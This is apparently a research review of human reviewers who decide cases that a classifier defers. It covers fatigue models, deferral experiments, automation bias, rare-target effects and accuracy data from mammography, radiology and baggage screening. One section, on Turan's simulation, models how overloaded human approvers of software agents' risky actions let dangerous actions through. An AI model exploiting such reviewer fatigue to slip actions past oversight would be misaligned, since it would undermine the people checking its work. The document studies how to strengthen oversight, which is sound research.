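| Flickr10K | Emotions in photographs, 8 classes | 64.4 | 63.3 |
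| MiceBone | Collagen fibres under a microscope, 3 classes | 86.1 | 84.6 |

On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues also varied the speed of fatigue. When every method had trained on the relevant fatigue curve, FALCON's lead over the best rival was 0.8 points with a reviewer who stayed above 80% accuracy, 3.8 points with normal fatigue, and 5.0 points with a reviewer who fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. Sharing the images between classifier and reviewer was more accurate than giving them all to either one when fatigue was normal or rapid, but not when the reviewer barely tired.

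These leads are weaker evidence about managing fatigue than they seem. The simulated reviewer's accuracy depends only on how many images the reviewer has already seen, so any 60 deferrals in a session produce the same expected number of correct answers, whichever images the system defers and whenever it defers them. At equal coverage, FALCON can be more accurate only by keeping images that the classifier is more likely to get right, or by deferring more in some sessions than in others. The limits also fix the amount of deferral in advance, although fatigue should change that amount more than anything else. An operator would have to choose the amount by comparing accuracy at different levels of coverage.

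Zhang and colleagues checked their curve against a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall (the share of cancers they found) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still outperformed the competing methods when the simulated reviewer followed that decline. This makes the assumed curve more plausible, but no radiologist took part in the test, and the images showed colon tissue.

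### Turan's simulation of an approver

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a model with a simpler fatigue curve to estimate the safest deferral rate directly. The study covered the approval of software agents' actions, such as deleting files or deploying code. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. The system allowed actions that scored below a threshold and deferred the others to a reviewer.

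The reviewer's reliability on the ℓth review is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to C reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. After 40 more, reliability reaches a floor of 20% and stays there. Turan counted the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous, and calculated how many would get through at each threshold.

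| Capacity C | Safest deferral rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when all are deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan assumed a perfect reviewer and set a very high penalty for missed dangers, the policy with the lowest total penalty for the same scorer was to defer almost everything. The fatigue assumption lowers the best deferral rate to between 64% and 72%.

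Even so, the safest deferral rates are far above the reviewer's capacity. At a 64% deferral rate, a reviewer with a capacity of 10 gets 80 reviews. The extra reviews are worthwhile because an exhausted reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions, while every dangerous action that skips review goes through. Much of the harm from deferring too much comes from safe actions, which use up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive. The best rate therefore depends on the 20% floor, for which Turan has no measurement, and on the order in which actions arrive.

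The safest rate also depends on the test set. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, and Turan deliberately included many ambiguous and disguised ones. In ordinary use, where nearly all actions are harmless, the safest rate would probably be much lower. The labels are also open to dispute. Three simulated reviewers, made by instructing a language model to be cautious, pragmatic or strict, agreed only moderately with one another, and their majority verdict matched Turan's label on 74% of actions.

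Turan states that the inverted U follows from the assumed reliability formula and is not a finding about real people. The model shows how large the effect could be if reviewers did tire in this way.

### Reviewers whose accuracy changes with time

In FALCON, the reviewer tires only from reviewing cases. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) instead assume that accuracy changes over a session or working day regardless of how many cases the system defers. Their system defers a case when the reviewer's current chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's. It estimates the reviewer's chance from the point in the session and whether the reviewer got recent deferred cases right.

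In this model, the system can benefit from sending more cases when the reviewer is more accurate and fewer when the reviewer is less accurate. Tracking the reviewer helps only if, for some cases, the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier at some points in the session and less accurate at others. Otherwise, the same decision about each case is right throughout.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the version that uses past results was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a method that ignored time. The simulated reviewers followed the accuracy curves of three real crowd workers. When the team replayed the workers' actual answers, the gains were 0.8, 1.8 and 3.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning when each worker tended to do badly. Withholding all information about the reviewer's past answers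 lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

The three workers were unusual. Of the 2,571 people who labelled 200 images each, only 18 had accuracy that fell by more than 10 points between the first half and the second, and half of them failed the dataset's attention checks. One of the three chosen workers was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, which looks more like giving up than gradual fatigue. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered fully. Smooth curves like FALCON's fit neither worker well. The task was short and easy, so large declines may be more common in harder work.

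For chest X-rays, the team took the shape of the decline from a study of radiology trainees over the working week and scaled it to the accuracy of three radiologists. The resulting variation was too small to change the deferral decision, so the team amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, in what it calls a stress test. With the amplified decline, the system's average score for separating patients with and without a finding rose from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain shows that the method can track a reviewer whose accuracy varies widely, but the need to amplify the variation suggests that tracking may add little for ordinary radiologists.

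Accuracy in this model doesn't depend on the deferral rate, so the model can't show whether more deferral makes reviewers less accurate. Changing the threshold with the time of day would be the right response to a reviewer who is always sleepy after lunch, but if workload causes the drop in accuracy, the operator needs to send fewer cases.

### A model with measured error rates

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, directly address the feedback between threshold and accuracy, using error rates they measured in people. In their model, software receives a batch of cases and can refer some of them to an operator, whose accuracy depends on the task load w, the number of cases referred from that batch.

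Like Yu and colleagues, they rank cases by how much a review is expected to save, but here the saving, which they call the referral index, depends on the load. For each possible load w, the method adds up the savings from the top w cases, then picks the load with the largest total. In the four-band example, 1,000 reviews leave 190 fewer errors than no review, and 2,000 reviews at a 12% error rate leave only 40 fewer, so the method would choose 1,000 over 2,000. Each total covers every referred case, so it includes the accuracy lost on the other cases when more are referred.

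To measure accuracy, the team gave volunteers a simulated radar screen and a written procedure for classifying objects as hostile or not. Each person completed 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. Followed perfectly, the procedure identifies 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6% of the others. Accuracy fell at higher loads, and a simple model matched the results to within about 10 percentage points. In that model, people need 12 seconds per object, so they follow the procedure for the first ten and run out of time for the rest, which the computer classifies at random. With 15 objects, people and computer together would identify about 75% of hostile objects and wrongly flag about 20% of the others.

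Much of the measured decline could therefore come from unfinished work rather than from worse judgments of the objects people reached. Participants could rest between rounds because the team wanted to exclude fatigue. The analysis also left out the 10 of 28 volunteers who had completed less than 55% of their tasks, and they were probably the people who coped worst with the load.

A second experiment, with 14 usable participants, compared the referral index with a policy that referred seven objects chosen at random from each batch of 30. The index led to significantly lower costs. But it rarely referred more than nine objects, so the workloads were similar, and the result mainly shows the value of choosing the right cases. In the team's simulations, a policy that chose cases by index but kept the load constant did almost as well as one that could also vary the load. The experiments didn't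 test whether giving people too many cases can make the system perform worse than it would with no review.

### Recovery and breaks

The reviewer recovers only between sessions in FALCON and never recovers in Turan's model. In both models, a review lowers later accuracy just as much when it follows an hour's rest as when it comes straight after another review. This simplification is reasonable for an uninterrupted hour of image reading, but not for a robotaxi agent who gets a request every few minutes.

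Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, model recovery with a quantity x between 0 and 1 that reflects how busy an operator has recently been. It changes at the rate

dx/dt = α(b − x)

where b is 1 while the operator works and 0 during rest, and α sets how quickly x responds. Performance suffers if x is too high or too low, so they require it to stay between two limits. The best schedule is to work without a break until x reaches the upper limit and then to alternate rest and work. With an upper limit of 0.85, an operator can keep working for nearly 85% of the time indefinitely.

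In a model like this, the pace of deferral matters more than the total. The same 200 cases could be harmless spread over a day but too many in one afternoon. An operator might get more benefit from spacing out the work or scheduling breaks than from raising the threshold. The lower limit also matters, since a reviewer who receives very few cases may do worse from inactivity. However, Bastopcu and Ulukus assume both limits, so their model doesn't show where accuracy begins to fall.

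People may also respond to pressure in ways that no smooth curve describes. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested in the laboratory how people balance accuracy against delay, and found that they systematically departed from the best policy for deciding when to stop gathering information.

### Measurements that would test the inverted U

If reviewers' accuracy falls fast enough as cases are added, deferring more cases must eventually increase harm. But we cannot tell from these models whether real reviewers' accuracy falls that fast at the workloads operators actually set.

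The most useful measurement would be reviewers' error rates at several workloads with the same mix of cases. An operator could vary the workload by changing the number of reviewers on duty at random from day to day, while leaving the threshold alone. Loosening the threshold would also add lower-risk cases to the queue, so average error could fall even as reviewers became less careful. The operator could measure the error rate at each workload by scattering cases with known answers through the queue. Records of breaks and of the time spent on each case would help distinguish the effects of fatigue from those of hurry.

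Random assignment is important because patterns in ordinary records can have several explanations. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), for instance, found that people reviewing code from AI agents approved more and commented less over time, but could not fully rule out that the reviewers' growing trust was justified.

A second measurement would compare total harm at deferral rates below and above the predicted peak. The total would have to include errors on the cases the system keeps. Nobody normally reviews those cases, so the operator would need to check a random sample of them. A rise in reviewers' errors alone would not show that the system had become less safe, because the additional reviews might still prevent more errors than they cause.

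A large effect would be easy to detect. By a standard calculation, an operator would need about 180 cases with known answers at each workload for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 12%, and more if reviewers differ widely. But in the four-band example, a rise from 4% to just over 4.5% is enough to make the third band not worth deferring, and detecting that would take about 25,500 such cases at each workload.

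## Experiments in which people decide the cases a machine defers

Experiments can test whether real reviewers become less accurate as a system defers more cases, but few vary the deferral rate. Many more give people a machine's advice on every case, and some of their findings also apply to deferral.

### An experiment that varied the deferral rate

The most direct test used face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Salehi, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task*, had people do this task with an automated face-verification system and varied how often the system deferred. They had security screening in mind, where legal and ethical considerations rule out full automation.

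Higher deferral rates were associated with higher sensitivity. In face-matching research, sensitivity usually means the ability to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, regardless of any bias towards one answer. Higher rates were also associated with a heavier workload, fewer cases completed in the time available, and lower trust in the system.

At most, this result fits the rising part of the inverted U, so it doesn't confirm the curve. If sensitivity has a peak, it lies at or beyond the highest rate tested.

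The rise could also occur because the added cases are easier. Suppose reviewers are right on 70% of the 400 riskiest cases and 90% of the next 600. Their accuracy is 70% if the system defers only the first group and 82% if it defers both. Even if the extra work lowered their accuracy by five percentage points in each group, their overall accuracy would be 77%, and they would still seem to do better with more work.

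Another possible explanation is that people trust the machine less. When it defers often, they may conclude that it is unreliable and look harder at the faces. In that case, some of the gain would disappear if the operator persuaded reviewers that the machine was reliable.

Sensitivity also leaves out the harm from waiting. Reviewers who complete fewer cases in an hour build up a backlog sooner.

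Workload can also rise because people have less time per case. In a student thesis, Hua (2023) showed 56 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They gave their own answer, saw a machine's answer and then gave a final one. The machine's answers improved their accuracy, but time pressure had no significant effect on performance. Accuracy did fall at higher loads in the radar experiment by Kaza and colleagues, perhaps because working through a procedure takes longer than judging a face.

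### What reviewers know about the deferral

Designers often estimate a reviewer's accuracy from records of people working alone. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people perform the same way when they know a machine has already assessed the case.

The photographs came from Snapshot Serengeti, a project whose volunteers label wildlife pictures from motion-triggered cameras. About 70% of the pictures are empty, because heat or wind can set off a camera. A classifier judged whether each picture contained an animal, and the system deferred those with scores in a middle range. In tests on old labels, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of pictures and the classifier on 97.2%. The researchers expected a system that deferred only 1% of pictures to do better than either. It would cut the number of pictures needing human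 review from about 109,000 a month to about 1,000, which would take at most three hours.

The team then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 pictures that the system had deferred, chosen so that the classifier was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 pictures under each of four conditions. The last two figures in the table are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

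| What people saw with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the machine | 58.4% |
| A note that the machine had deferred | 61.9% |
| The machine's prediction | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

All four figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing and far below the 96% that volunteers achieved on ordinary pictures. The comparison is loose because these were different people with only brief training, but it shows how misleading a reviewer's overall accuracy can be as a guide to their accuracy on deferred cases.

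At this level, a few points of accuracy make a large difference to the benefit of review. The classifier alone would get 500 of every 1,000 such pictures right. People who knew nothing about the machine would get 584 right, adding 84 correct answers. With the note, people would add 119, about two fifths more, and with the prediction alone they would add only about 66.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note helped because people inferred that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They didn't record how long people looked, which would have helped to test this. The note appeared on half the pictures in the experiment, but in a real review queue the system has deferred every case, so the note would appear every time and may soon lose its effect.

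Showing people the classifier's prediction caused harm because wrong predictions influenced them more than right ones. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People judging alone already agreed with the classifier on 70% of the answers it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more people's answers. People were also more likely to follow the classifier when they were unsure of their own answer.

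The team chose pictures on which the classifier was right half the time. If people's accuracy stayed the same both on pictures the classifier got right and on pictures it got wrong, showing them its prediction would help once it was right on more than about 63% of the deferred pictures. But above about 60%, the classifier would be more accurate than the reviewers, so the system should not have deferred those pictures. More generally, nudging reviewers towards the machine's answer helps on average when the machine is more accurate than they are, and deferral is meant for cases where it isn't.

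However, the experiment tested the effect of showing people a prediction, not the facts behind it. Such facts can tell a reviewer more about the case, as when a fraud analyst sees that a customer's card and delivery address are in different countries. Bondi and colleagues also gave the same test to two experts on the Serengeti pictures. The note helped both, but the rest of their results differed from those of the other participants, and the team doubts that its specific results would hold for other data or other reviewers.

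### Machines that advise on every case

In most experiments on people and machines working together, the machine answers every case and the person makes the final decision. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) asked people to match 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with a simulated system's answers. They truthfully told participants that the system was right on 97.6% of pairs and asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

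With this help, accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while a control group without help stayed at 75%. In a second version, where the system also gave a score for how similar the faces were, accuracy reached 87%. Anyone who had accepted every answer would have scored 97.6%.

The system was wrong on only two of the 84 pairs, but participants in the first version made about 14 errors each. Automation bias can therefore account for at most two of each participant's errors, and the other 12 or more must have come from overruling correct answers.

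Deferral would have prevented most of these mistakes, because people can't overrule decisions they never see. Carragher and Hancock placed the system's errors on the pairs closest to its cut-off for a match. If the system had deferred the four pairs nearest the cut-off on each side, without showing its answers, and people had been right on 75% of those eight, there would have been two errors in total. There were about 14 when people reviewed every pair. But the system alone also made two errors, so deferral would not have improved on it without fewer deferred pairs or better reviewers.

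Some reviewers are more accurate than others. In an earlier study that Carragher and Hancock cite, the accuracy of individual passport officers ranged from 57% to 95%. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a real face-recognition program that was right on about 93% of pairs. Of their 94 participants, 30 were more accurate than that without any help. Each judged only 48 pairs without help, so some were probably lucky, but the spread suggests that choosing reviewers by measured ability could matter as much as choosing the threshold.

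Automation bias still appears when researchers look only at the machine's errors. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the system wrongly called two mismatched pairs of faces matches. Accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 points between the unaided and aided stages, compared with about three points among people who received none of the system's answers. Two pairs are not many, but because the comparison uses the same pairs, it separates the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the faces.

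That separation is harder to make in the experiments by Kokje and colleagues. In one experiment, participants did about 19% better when the program's answer was right than when it was wrong. In another, they did 29% worse when it was wrong. These gaps may be partly because the pairs that confused the program were also hard for people. According to *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025), people and face-recognition systems make different types of errors, but the camera-trap study found considerable overlap on its pictures. Deferring cases achieves little if people fail on the same ones as the machine.

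People also find it difficult to ignore a machine's answer when told to. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants did better with correct labels than with wrong ones, even when told to ignore them. After a round in which every label was correct and participants got feedback on their performance, they relied on the labels more and made more errors when wrong ones appeared. A machine's errors can therefore be more dangerous after a period in which it has performed well.

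Some of the labels in that study read "unresolved", which is close to telling a reviewer that the machine has deferred. According to Carragher and Hancock, accuracy was lower on these pairs than on correctly labelled ones. The researchers assigned the labels without regard to how hard the faces were, so the difference is probably because reviewers lacked the hint that a correct label gives. The study had no unaided comparison, so it can't show whether the word "unresolved" helped or hurt.

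Showing people more detail about the machine's reasoning has helped only a little. When Kokje and colleagues added a similarity score to the program's answer, overall accuracy rose by 1.1 points but did not improve on the cases the program got wrong. Participants also became more certain of their decisions. The program's errors tended to have scores close to its cut-off, so a deferral rule would have caught many of them. The team suggests that deferring only the uncertain cases may work better.

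### Asking for the person's answer first

If seeing the machine's answer biases a reviewer, a natural remedy is to collect the reviewer's own answer first, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues examined a related design in which people could request advice. They summarise early results on such designs, which suggest that overall accuracy does not change significantly, but that people's confidence in their decisions and how they rely on the advice do.

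An experiment with heart sounds gives more reason for doubt. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. They had help from a system that, according to the instructions, had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Half saw the system's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first and could then revise.

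The system got steadily worse, as if it had developed a fault. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the team also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which gave the physicians another clue that something had gone wrong.

The physicians' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Those who answered before seeing the machine's advice showed no significant decline in their initial answers, so the advice was leading them to change correct answers to wrong ones. In the last block, this group's final answers were right on 52% of recordings, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the machine's answer before giving their own.

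That gap went against the team's prediction and may not hold up in a larger study, since each group had only 24 people. More strikingly, few physicians noticed the fault. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly whether it had changed. The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses dropped sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves first.

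In the last block, where all the machine's answers were wrong, the physicians rejected more than half of them but still trusted the machine too much. They had trusted it too little in the first block, where they were 81% accurate and the machine was 90% accurate.

Evidence about patients' outcomes may not stop physicians from following a system's mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a system that wrongly divided fictitious patients by how well a treatment would work for them. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups, and in the other it didn't work at all. The physicians had enough information to see that the division was wrong, but they still followed it, and in the second experiment they did not realise that the treatment was useless.

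Deferral would make a fault like the one in the heart-sound study even harder for reviewers to spot. If the faulty system remained confident, its wrong answers would never reach them, and the review queue might look normal. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should monitor a system's performance across many patients, because they are better placed to notice a change than a physician treating one patient at a time.

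### How deferral changes the mix of cases

Deferral also changes how often reviewers see what they are looking for. Carragher and Hancock describe electronic passport gates, which compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph and refer the traveller to an officer when they can't match the two. European border guidelines require such gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers.

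Suppose 10 of every 10,000 travellers are impostors. An officer who checked everyone would find one impostor per 1,000 travellers. A gate that only just met the guidelines would refer about 500 genuine travellers and nearly all the impostors to the officer, so about one in 50 of the people the officer saw would be an impostor. Impostors would still be rare, but 20 times as common as when the officer checked everyone.

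Loosening the threshold has the opposite effect. If reviewers can see the machine's answer, the targets they look for are the cases it got wrong. In the four-band example from the earlier sections, these cases make up a smaller share of the queue as the deferral rate rises.

| Bands the system defers | Deferral rate | Deferred cases the system would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4% | 35% |
| 35% and 15% | 10% | 23% |
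| 35%, 15% and 5% | 20% | 14% |
| All | 100% | 3% |

If the prevalence effect is strong, deferring more cases could make reviewers less accurate even if they never felt tired or hurried. This could produce an inverted U, and hiring more reviewers would not prevent it, because each would still see mostly harmless cases.

The strength of this effect varies across face-matching experiments. According to Kokje and colleagues, Papesh and Goldinger found in 2014 that people were significantly worse at spotting mismatched faces when mismatches were rare. Bindemann and colleagues in 2010, and Baker and Bindemann in 2025, found no significant difference. One possible reason is that Papesh and Goldinger told participants after each decision whether they were right, which may have taught them to expect matches.

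In Kokje and colleagues' own test with a machine's advice, 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, but participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. When 5% of pairs are mismatches, someone who always answers "match" is right 95% of the time but catches no impostors. Favouring the common answer may reduce total errors while increasing missed impostors, the errors that matter most at a border.

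The experiment was also too small to rule out a large effect on mismatches. The 5% block had two mismatches and the 10% block four, so a single unusually hard or easy pair could change the result. In the 10% block, the estimates were compatible with anything from no change to a 14-fold drop in the odds of judging a mismatch correctly, relative to a match.

Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, also made mismatches rare (10% of the pairs) and gave participants advice from a face-recognition system. Kokje and colleagues report that participants again leaned towards "match", especially when the system gave only a yes-or-no answer. That study did not test a balanced set of pairs for comparison, and people are generally worse at mismatches than at matches, so the rarity of mismatches may not have caused all of the bias.

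On this evidence, when targets are rare, people's bias towards one answer changes more reliably than their ability to tell cases apart. An operator could in principle correct a bias, for example by asking reviewers to refer every doubtful pair for a second look, but a loss of ability would be harder to correct.

The same evidence complicates using planted cases to measure reviewers' accuracy. Planting mostly targets makes targets more common in the queue, which may make reviewers more willing to report them. The test would then overstate how well reviewers do in normal work. Planting harmless cases as well, in the usual proportion, avoids this but requires far more planted cases.

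### Volunteers, invented errors and unhurried work

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers or students. This may matter less than it seems for face matching, because experienced officers in the passport study scored the same on average as untrained people. Professional experience also did not affect the results of the heart-sound experiment. But professionals may know how a machine they have used for years tends to behave, and an experiment with a new machine can't capture that knowledge.

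The researchers often invented part of the machine's behaviour. The real network behind Carragher and Hancock's system matched all 168 pairs correctly, so they added errors to the pairs nearest the cut-off, where a real system would be likely to make them. Fysh and Bindemann chose which labels would be wrong, and some of those errors would have been obvious to any observer. People may treat a machine that makes absurd mistakes differently from one that fails only on hard cases. In the heart-sound study, the fault developed within 40 recordings and the last ten answers were all wrong, whereas a real fault might be milder and come and go.

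The participants also faced no penalty for mistakes. Kokje and colleagues note that people may agree with a machine more readily when they have little incentive to check it, and cite early evidence that incentives reduce this tendency. Automation bias could therefore be weaker among reviewers who are held accountable for their decisions, but it could also be stronger where managers reward speed, as they did in the Robodebt scheme.

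The camera-trap task took 20 to 30 minutes and the experiments by Carragher and Hancock averaged 18 minutes, so participants were fairly fresh and the results don't show the effects of fatigue over a working day.

Participants also had no queue of cases waiting, so taking longer over a difficult one delayed nobody. In the face-matching experiments by Carragher and Hancock and by Kokje and colleagues, each pair of faces stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The physicians could replay a heart sound as often as they liked.

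## Studies of reviewers' accuracy over long sessions and high volumes

Researchers have used hospital and airport records of professionals who search images for hours to look for a decline in accuracy that would not appear in short experiments. In nearly all of these studies, no automated system had filtered the cases, so people saw every case, including the easy ones.

A heavy workload could make reviewers less accurate in at least four ways. If they get more cases in the same hours, they have less time for each one. They may also grow tired, or stop reading prompts that rarely matter, which psychologists call habituation. Finally, they may want stronger evidence before they call something a cancer or a weapon, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets, even if their ability to tell targets from non-targets has not changed.

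### Reading order in breast screening

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35 women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested for a vigilance decrement at 46 screening centres, where software chose at random whether the two readers saw a batch in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1.2 million women and 360 readers.

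Suppose two readers each miss 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second, and their misses are independent. If they read in the same order, both miss 1% of the cancers in the first half and 9% in the second, or 5% overall. If one of them reads the batch in reverse, every woman gets one fresh reader and one tired reader, and both miss 3% of the cancers. So if there is a decrement, reading in different orders should lead to more detected cancers, and more disagreements between readers, than reading in the same order.

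The trial found neither. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. They called back 4.14% and 4.17% of women for further tests, respectively, and disagreed about 3.43% and 3.48%. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but detection was also unaffected at the 16 centres whose systems concealed it.

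However, reversing the order is a weaker test than the trial's size suggests. Even with a decline as steep as the one in the example above, reversing the order would raise the detection rate by only about 0.02 percentage points, which is within the trial's margin of error.

The same data allow a more sensitive comparison between women whose cases a reader saw early in a batch and those seen late. The software also chose at random whether the first reader worked through the batch forwards or backwards, so the two groups should be alike. First readers' odds of detecting a cancer were 1% lower at the 40th case than at the first, with a margin of error from 7% lower to 5% higher. Meanwhile, the share of women they wanted to call back fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

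A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and many readers go straight to the next. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore used the trial's records to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. They also counted cancers diagnosed within the next three years as possible misses. Between the start of a session and the 200th case, the share of women called back fell from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers detected did not change significantly.

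That result is still consistent with a small decline. The estimate for each five additional cases implies that the odds of detecting a cancer fall by about 4% over 100 cases, with a margin of error from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women that found a small but significant decline, with 5% fewer cancers detected and 19% fewer false alarms after 100 cases. The two studies reached different conclusions, but their estimates of the decline in detection are close, and both are well below the 15% fall in the 1997 study that Zhang and colleagues used to check FALCON's fatigue curve.

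The drop in false alarms suggests that readers became less willing to call women back, rather than less able to see cancers. At the start of a session, they call back many women with only minimal signs of cancer. As they become stricter, most of the women they stop calling back are healthy. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the rates at the start of a session and at the 200th case would amount to 28,400 women.

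These mammogram readers set their own pace, took breaks when they chose, and could look at each image until they decided. In the first vigilance studies, in the 1940s, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for brief jumps over two hours, and they detected fewer of the jumps after about 30 minutes. Reviewing a queue of deferred cases is usually more like reading mammograms, because the cases wait, whereas a safety driver's job is more like the observers' task. But reading 200 mammograms that software had deferred as too difficult to classify would probably be more tiring than reading 200 ordinary ones.

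### Volume and shift length in radiology

Studies of other radiologists' errors more often find that busy or long shifts do harm, but many of their results have other possible explanations.

One way to look for tiredness is to compare night work with day work. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), corrections to emergency reports were no more frequent at night than by day. The radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and their hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift, so a slower pace and better rest may have offset the late hours. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025) reviews larger studies that found more major errors overnight. Rates rose from 0.13% to 0.14% for X-rays, ultrasound and CT, and from 0.15% to 0.23% for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels.

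*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest result on volume. It is based on a US academic hospital's records of errors from 2014 to 2020. According to Radiology Business, radiologists made 1.59 recorded errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with up to 26 scans, and 2.58 on busier shifts. That is a 62% increase. Suppose the reviewers' error rate in the four-band example rose by the same proportion, from 4% to 6.5%, when the system began deferring the third band too. Total errors would be 170, compared with 130 if the system deferred only two bands.

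The hospital's records include only errors that somebody later noticed, and busy shifts may bring more difficult patients. An earlier study led by Ivanovic compared scans with and without errors at a similar hospital. Radiologists spent longer on the scans they got wrong, an average of 16.3 minutes against 14.8, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*. Shorter reading times for those scans would be more likely if haste were the main cause, but hard cases take longer and are easier to get wrong, so reading times in ordinary records can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the same study linked errors to higher shift volume, though only on weekdays, and more strongly to weekend work.

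In *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, which covers 2.9 million examinations by radiologists working remotely, shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. This difference is about what one would expect if accuracy did not depend on volume, because a radiologist who reads more examinations has more chances to make an error. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average size of a shift with an error would be the overall mean plus the variance divided by the mean. With a mean of 67.6 and a standard deviation of 60.24, that comes to about 121.

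The timing of the errors is better evidence of tiredness. They peaked between 10 and 12 hours into the shift, although more or harder cases may also have arrived then. Working more days in a row made no significant difference. As Health Imaging notes, remote practices like this one handle more overnight and urgent scans than most, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

Some evidence links errors more directly to pace. Radiology Business reports that trainee radiologists studied by Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues had nearly three times the odds of a miss on busier shifts, and made more errors at busy moments within a shift. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate increases missed findings by 25%. That increase is far smaller than in the *Queue & AI* example, where halving the checking time made misses five times as common. But it would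 still raise the reviewers' error rate in the four-band example from 4% to 5%, enough that the third band would not be worth deferring.

### Airport screeners

Airports can measure accuracy more directly. Many insert pictures of weapons and other prohibited items into the X-ray images of randomly chosen bags and record whether the screener notices. Random insertion makes it less likely that harder test images appear on busy days. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues found in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that the scores also predict whether screeners catch people who carry real prohibited items in covert tests. Even a moderately reliable score for one screener requires about 100 test images.

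Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 test images shown to 1,482 screeners at a European airport. Detection fell as a session went on and as bags per minute rose, and it fell fastest when the pace was high. The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in time on task lowered the detection rate by about 0.3 percentage points from about 87%, and the same increase in pace lowered it by about 0.2.

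Differences between screeners were much larger. The model by Latscha and colleagues implies that a screener one standard deviation above average detects about 92% of the items, and a screener one standard deviation below average detects about 80%. Working in a quiet room away from the passengers added 1.1 points, more than the effect of a typical difference in time or pace.

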